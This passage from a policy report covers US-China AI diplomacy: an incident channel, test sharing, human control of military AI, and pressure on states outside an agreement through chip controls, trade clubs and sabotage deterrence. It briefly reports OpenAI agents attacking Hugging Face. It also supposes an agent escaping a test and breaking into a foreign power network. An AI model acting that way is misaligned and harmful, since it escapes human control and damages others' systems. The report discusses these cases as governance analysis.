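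The texts don't define an incident. American officials had proposed alerts for those that count as threats to national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA had different thresholds in mind:

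- Paul Triolo, the specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects an alert when an autonomous agent gets unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would distinguish accidents during research from deliberate attacks. If an incident affected nuclear command systems, she would want word to reach both leaders quickly.

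The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because it did no serious physical or economic damage. Yet it was one of the clearest warnings so far about loss of control. A low threshold gives each government more warning but also requires it to reveal more of its own companies' failures.

The channel would also have to be fast. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would be far too slow if agents were spreading through another country's networks. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, and that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Each government would also have to answer when the other called. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

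A working channel between the two governments could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A prompt call from Washington, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, would make retaliation less likely and help the engineers stop the agent.

The channel could also help prevent false alarms about cheating from ending a later agreement on limits. In the earlier example, the agreement had a 40 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years. If conversations through the channel cleared up half of the false alarms, that chance would fall to about 22 per cent.

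The channel was apparently still unfinished in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that the two countries were establishing it. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say in his prepared remarks whether it was operating.

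### Comparing tests

In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

This is probably the most useful offer either government has made so far. China's compulsory tests mostly check for forbidden content, while American and British testers have more experience testing for the most dangerous abilities. Better tests abroad would make Americans safer, much as better locks on Soviet missiles did.

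Some of the best test material would be hard to share. A thorough test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains expert knowledge of how to make one, and a test of hacking ability can also be used to train a hacking model. The two sides could exchange the general method and the results while keeping the questions secret. Even then, the exchange could inform developers who are already careful but couldn't make others take precautions, because no law in either country would require developers to run the tests on every frontier model or act on the results.

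### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne republished his remarks from Reuters in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

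Bessent's interview is almost the only evidence for this agreement. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state news agency report that Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which could refer to civilian systems as easily as military ones. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. By contrast, both governments included the Lima promise about nuclear weapons in their official accounts.

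The Shenzhen promise covers many more weapons than the Lima one, but it is unclear what it forbids. One question, raised in the Czech article, is whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each of 200 targets listed by a program is "involved", but has little time to check them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that China's army wants AI precisely because it speeds up decisions.

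*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Monitoring would be very hard, because a drone that needs a human's permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army can change from one to the other with a software update. Unlike the nuclear promise, this one might also be a disadvantage in a war, when a side that waits for humans could lose to one that doesn't. The understanding is therefore a poor model for an agreement on frontier AI, where inspectors could at least count chips.

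### Which government is in the way

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and anything that might "control or stifle" it. He also called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements that needed careful handling. Xi asked that the two countries coordinate against security risks. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese account reports that Trump also called for cooperation, but it describes no specific safety mechanism.

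The United States is the obstacle to global rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. China supports global rules, but this has not required it to give anything up, because it can count on the United States to block them. Nobody will know how sincere China's support is until the United States agrees to a proposal.

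China was the obstacle to agreement on loss of control in 2024, when its delegates in Geneva wouldn't take the subject seriously. That seems to have changed. Chinese officials now describe the danger in their own documents, and Bessent has listed uncontrollable agents among the possible topics for the dialogue. Both governments refused to sign the A Coruña declaration on military AI.

The disagreement over export controls on chips is harder to attribute to one side. China has treated the controls as part of any conversation about AI safety. The United States wants to keep them regardless of the dialogue, and issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Both countries would have to compromise to trade access to chips for safety commitments. Such a deal may also be less valuable than it was, since Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed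 to buy, according to what Bessent told CNBC.

Neither government has publicly asked the other to limit the speed of AI development. China probably would not pause alone, but any prediction that it would refuse a joint limit with inspections is a guess, because it has never had to answer such an offer.

### A ceiling or a foundation

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said before the May summit that American policymakers saw AI as a winner-take-all race and so gave almost no support to formal talks on governing it.

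Remler worries more about a bad agreement than a failed one. China could say that it is behind and ask for easier terms, as it has in other negotiations. Many in Washington now think China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity deal with the Obama administration put American companies at a disadvantage. This is a reason to insist on equal limits and good inspections, but a weaker reason to avoid talks, because exchanging information about accidents doesn't disadvantage either side.

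Others think small steps could lead to larger ones. Triolo believes an incident channel could stay useful even when tensions are high, and Sisson thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Liu Chong, of the Chinese think tank CICIR, has proposed that the two countries start by agreeing on shared terms for AI risks. Without shared terms, they will struggle to agree on what counts as losing control of the technology. A Chinese expert whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China also wants incident reporting and early warning, but she doesn't want "AI security" to become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange.

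The Cold War offers some support for the optimists. In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Eight months later they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. The same negotiators had been working on both agreements since 1969, so the first didn't cause the second. Those parallel talks are an important difference from 2026, when no one is negotiating limits on AI alongside the incident channel.

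McGuire may well be right about what the two governments would accept today. His estimate would have been lower in March 2026, before Mythos, when the Trump administration had held no talks with China on AI. A worse accident could again change what they would accept, and the governments could then move faster if they already had a channel for talks, a common vocabulary and engineers who knew each other.

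It isn't clear whether the second session of the dialogue took place in November as promised. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At the summit, a published definition of an incident would be a better sign of progress than another statement about human control. A real warning sent through the channel would be an even better sign.

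## Bringing in states that stay outside an agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of today's frontier AI development, but other states could go on building what those two had given up. Few of them could do so now, and those few would all need imported chips. More will be able to as training gets cheaper, so an agreement meant to last more than a few years has to make joining more attractive than staying out.

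### Who else could train a frontier model

About a tenth of the world's AI computing power lies outside the United States and China. China has about 15 per cent and the United States has most of the rest, according to data cited by Gomes. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing power) with the chips AI needs.

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a model the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. By the earlier arithmetic for secret training runs, a run of that size needs about 79,000 Nvidia H100s for six months. Several countries have developers that want to work on this scale.

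| Country | Leading developers | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute, MBZUAI | Needs American export licences |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Needs American export licences |
| France | Mistral | Much less money than American rivals |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Its leading laboratory belongs to an American company |
| Japan | SoftBank, NTT, Preferred Networks | Few very large clusters |
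| South Korea | LG, Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage | Chips divided among several owners |
| India | Sarvam | Few chips for its size |
| Russia | Sber, Yandex | Sanctions on advanced chips |

As of late 2026, no developer controlled from any of these countries is known to have trained a frontier model. The Emirates may have the easiest path to training one. The first 200 megawatts of a huge site planned there with OpenAI could power about 143,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in a little over three months. But American companies will use much of that capacity, and the US government can stop the supply of new chips. Chatham House describes the arrangement as a bargain in which the Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for access to American models and data centres.

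South Korea announced in October 2025 that it would get 260,000 Nvidia chips by 2030, which the government and four business groups would share. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has about 24,000 chips and would need about 20 months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, if it did nothing else.

All eight countries depend on foreign processors, even South Korea, which makes the memory, and Japan, which makes much of the equipment and materials. Only China has a serious alternative to American designs. If the United States and China agreed to supply chips only to states that accepted the same limits, they could stop most newcomers. If they disagreed, a state that lost one supplier could turn to the other, although China has few chips to spare.

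This control weakens with time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, the number of chips needed would fall from 79,000 to about 26,000 after one year, 8,800 after two and 2,900 after three. Jupiter would be almost big enough after one year, and a British university machine with about 5,400 chips would be big enough before the end of the third year.

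The number of countries that can match the newest American models might remain very small, because those models will keep improving. Gomes points out that the large price falls, such as a 280-fold drop in two years in the cost of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, apply to already trained models, while the computing for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. The distance to the leader matters for national prestige, but safety depends more on how many states can build a model that is dangerous regardless of how it compares with the best, and that number will rise even if the leaders stay far ahead.

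### Rules that follow the customer

A government can regulate foreign developers by making its rules a condition of selling to its citizens. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign company must appoint a representative in the EU. If its model is large enough to count as a systemic risk, the company must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

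The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the influence of European Union rules outside Europe the "Brussels effect". In her 2020 book of that name, she argues that companies adopt European standards worldwide when the European market is too big to abandon and making a separate version for it costs more than following one strict standard everywhere. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, often because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to do the same.

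Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected parts of the AI Act to spread, especially among large American technology companies. They argued that a rule is more likely to spread if it applies early in a product's development. A company can easily add a warning label for Europeans alone, but if a rule affects how it trains the underlying model, complying everywhere is cheaper than training two models. Tests for dangerous abilities are in between, because a company needs to run them only once per model but can ignore the results outside Europe.

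There is little evidence of the effect among Chinese companies so far. The European Commission's first list of signatories to its voluntary code for complying with the Act, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Tencent excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licence for its open-weight Hunyuan models. It formally gave up customers there instead of changing its normal practice, although the licence doesn't stop people there from downloading the files.

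DeepSeek took a similar position on data protection. When the Italian regulator asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what it did with users' data, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from Italian app stores when the regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. But when Italy's consumer authority complained that DeepSeek didn't warn users clearly enough about false answers, the company promised better warnings, and the authority closed the case.

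These responses make commercial sense. Suppose a Chinese laboratory earns €100 million a year in Europe. It would pay €10 million for extra tests to keep that income, but it would leave if a European rule delayed all its models by three months and cost it €400 million at home. Governments can therefore use market access to get foreign developers to take cheap precautions, but rarely to get them to slow down.

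Some dangerous systems never reach a market. A laboratory can have an accident with a model it has not offered to anyone in Europe, and the Act doesn't cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exemptions in many of the legal systems it examines. It also notes that outsiders cannot tell whether rules for military AI are secret or don't exist.

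### Clubs that charge outsiders

A group of states can make staying out of an agreement less attractive by jointly penalising outsiders. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled this for carbon emissions. He divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joined an agreement only if membership left it better off. Without penalties, the only stable agreements required almost no emissions cuts, because every region preferred to leave the cuts to others.

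Nordhaus then let members put the same tariff on everything they imported from outsiders. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, most regions joined when the tariff was a few per cent. At $100 a ton, most stayed out even when it was 10 per cent. Modest penalties could therefore be enough for an AI club that asked members to test their models, but a club that asked them to give up superintelligence would need far larger ones.

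The 1987 Montreal Protocol used trade in a more targeted way. It limited CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and aerosol cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with outsiders and to stop importing products that contained them. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers. The trade restrictions also reduced leakage, because a factory couldn't escape the limits by moving to a country outside the treaty. Scott Barrett, the economist who applied the weakest-link rule to treaties, gives the restrictions much of the credit for the protocol's success.

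The protocol also offered rewards. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made joining cheap. AI has no obvious equivalent to these substitutes, unless researchers find a way to build very capable systems that are also safe.

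### How a non-member would fare

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a club of this kind for AI. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, not companies or individual models, by checking whether each had adequate rules for its developers and enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling chips to those states. The proposal is partly based on the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, so that banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with suspicion.

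A hypothetical state has 100,000 H100s, a national AI company and $100 billion a year in exports to members. The organisation finds that the state's regulator lets the company skip safety tests, so it refuses the certificate.

The state first loses some of its exports. If a tenth of its exports count as made with AI, and 30 per cent of the price of those goods is income the state can't replace, it loses $3 billion a year. If half count, it loses $15 billion. This penalty will grow automatically as AI spreads through the economy, but so will the harm to members, who have to do without the goods. If the state sells oil and its engineers use AI to manage the wells, members will be tempted to decide that oil doesn't count.

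The outside state's supply of chips stops as well, but the 100,000 it has already bought still work. They could repeat Grok 4's training in just under five months. Suppose that members' largest training runs grow fourfold each year, close to the past trend, while the outsider's stay the same size. After three years, the outsider's runs would be one sixty-fourth the size of the members'. But if methods improve as fast as before and the outsider can learn them, its old chips would achieve about 27 times as much as they did at the start. It would be far behind its competitors but could still build a model much more capable than today's. A chip ban therefore gives states a strong incentive to join, but does little to guarantee safety if one stays out anyway.

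To join, this state might need only to have a competent regulator and accept a few months' delay to some models. Trager and colleagues want to make joining easier for poorer states by letting the organisation monitor companies on their behalf. Rich states keep their secrets because their own regulators, not foreign inspectors, deal with the companies.

Penalties often fail because every member would like the others to impose them. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an outsider would risk losing its own certificate. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think a few major players could start the club and that it would then grow.

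The Montreal Protocol gives a reason to doubt the import ban. Its members considered banning imports of goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. An inspector can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't easily tell how a circuit board was cleaned. Most goods made with AI present the same problem. Customs officers would have to rely on paperwork, or ban everything from the country and accept the economic damage. Software and online services are easier to check because the AI is usually part of what the customer buys.

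The scheme also depends on which states join. If the United States, its allies and China were all members, few other states could easily stay out. If China stayed out, members would have to ban a large part of their imports from the world's biggest exporter, and recent experience suggests they wouldn't do it for long. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent in April 2025, China responded with its own tariffs and limits on rare metal exports, and within about a month both sides had cut their tariffs sharply. If the United States stayed out, the members would lose the main designer of the chips they wanted to withhold.

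Like the European Act, the scheme covers only civilian AI. A state determined to avoid it could put its laboratory under the army. The laboratory would then lose its foreign customers, but a government that wants superintelligence for military reasons may not mind.

### The threat of sabotage

A state that ignores markets might still fear sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a strategy on this fear. They expect great powers to threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks likely to produce superintelligence, because the rival could dominate them if it controlled the superintelligence or destroy them if it lost control. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would try for a monopoly on superintelligence because it would expect the attempt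 to fail.

The strategy's premises are that rivals can see a dangerous project in time, that they can disable it, and that the state running it believes they will.

To detect a rival's push for superintelligence, a state has to know what to look for. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, which he thinks would take months to produce superintelligence and would be visible to spies. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that this is the latest point at which anyone could react, and that a state can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't predict how capable their next model will be, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this difficulty its main objection to deterrence.

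Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that laboratories' security is lax and their data centres are too big and hot to hide easily. They don't think a red line has to be exact, noting that American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response and that no rival has tested the limit. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their strategy.

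Events since then support MIRI's point about the gradual approach to full automation. By September 2026, both Amodei and the Chinese committee TC260 had reported signs of recursive self-improvement, but neither the US nor the Chinese government publicly treated this as crossing a line. This shows how easily the stages before full automation can pass as ordinary progress, though both governments might still respond to full automation itself.

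The objection to the second premise is that sabotage would delay a project without ending it. A developer can go back to an earlier version of its model, repair the damage or move elsewhere. A MIRI author reports that in the war games they had seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. The sample is small, and the players had to guess what real attacks would achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a delay is useful, and that a competitor that has to protect everything against attack has less to spend on research.

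A delay may still be too weak a threat. In the earlier example of cheating on an agreement, only a 96 per cent chance of being caught in time would deter a state that expected dominance from racing alone. By the same reasoning, sabotage would need to succeed about 96 times in 100. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a RAND commentary on the strategy, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which argues that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is attacked, so it might as well try. Threatening wider damage would deter more, but it would also bring the two sides closer to war. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with small steps that show growing alarm and give the other side a chance to stop.

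The third premise, that the threat is believable, is doubtful between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might accept the risk of American superintelligence rather than risk such a response. People also regard training a model as normal business but bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this attitude to change as governments understand the stakes, and compare it to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Deterrence also works only on people who know about the threat. *Against racing to AGI* warns that there will always be some who don't, and that a government unaware of the threat can provoke an attack by accident.

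MAIM also conflicts with good security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. Few companies could deliberately achieve that level of security. Protections that make a model hard to steal help whatever other countries do, but they would tend to weaken this form of deterrence.

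A joint threat by the United States and China would be far more believable against a state without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but the record of such attacks is mixed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that after Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret weapons programme. A bombed AI laboratory might likewise reopen somewhere harder to find, backed by a government that no longer cared about trade.

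MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their collection in large data centres, which outsiders can observe long before anyone builds superintelligence. RAND researchers suggest reducing the fear that would lead to an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's breakthrough, so that nobody believes coming first would be decisive. Resilience gives other governments less reason to start a war over a rumoured breakthrough, though it doesn't stop a reckless outsider from losing control of its own system.

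### What middle powers can do together

Middle powers, meaning influential states other than the United States and China, need not wait for those two to act. If they do wait, they could face terms like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would admit other states to its American and Chinese council only if they had significant power or special influence over AI development. Keeping the council small would help it act quickly, but it would also give other states a strong interest in having something to bargain with.

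One option is for several countries to build a frontier model together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the aircraft maker Airbus. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the plan, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and European and allied computing power should be enough for a frontier model within a few years. Keeping up afterwards would take much more money. American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion.

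Such a project would give its members a say in negotiations over AI, but it would also add a competitor. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the teams are fully hostile to each other, adding a third raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. A project run by friendly democracies would probably be less hostile and could publish its safety methods for everyone, but it could still give the two leaders another reason to hurry.

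A cheaper plan is to stay independent without matching the leaders. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers to build enough capacity to be able to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. These plans wouldn't by themselves restrain anyone, but they would protect the countries involved from pressure, which would help if they later wanted to support limits that one of the superpowers opposes.

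Middle powers have their greatest influence over the supply of chips, which depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, suggests that these countries could threaten to sell to China instead of the United States unless they were guaranteed access to American frontier AI. It suggests they could later demand the ability to switch off American data centres, in case the United States abandoned the bargain once it had superintelligence. Forethought admits that threatening to sell to China is far outside what politicians would now consider.

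The suppliers have good reasons not to make this threat. ASML's lithography machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. Carrying out the threat would also speed up Chinese development, which would increase the danger if Chinese laboratories are less careful. The threat might win the middle powers better access to AI, but it includes no demand that would make AI safer.

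A coalition that feared superintelligence could refuse to supply or trade with any state that rejected a ban on it, including the United States and China. This would be like Nordhaus's climate club, but with the largest economies outside and a very demanding condition of entry, so it would probably fail for the reasons in his model. More modest conditions would have a better chance. Taiwanese and South Korean factories could record every advanced chip they make, and countries that host data centres, such as Malaysia and the Emirates, could require operators to identify large customers and report accidents. Neither step would do much harm to the United States or China, so they would have little reason to punish the countries that took it. The records would also make it harder for a newcomer to assemble a large cluster of chips unnoticed.
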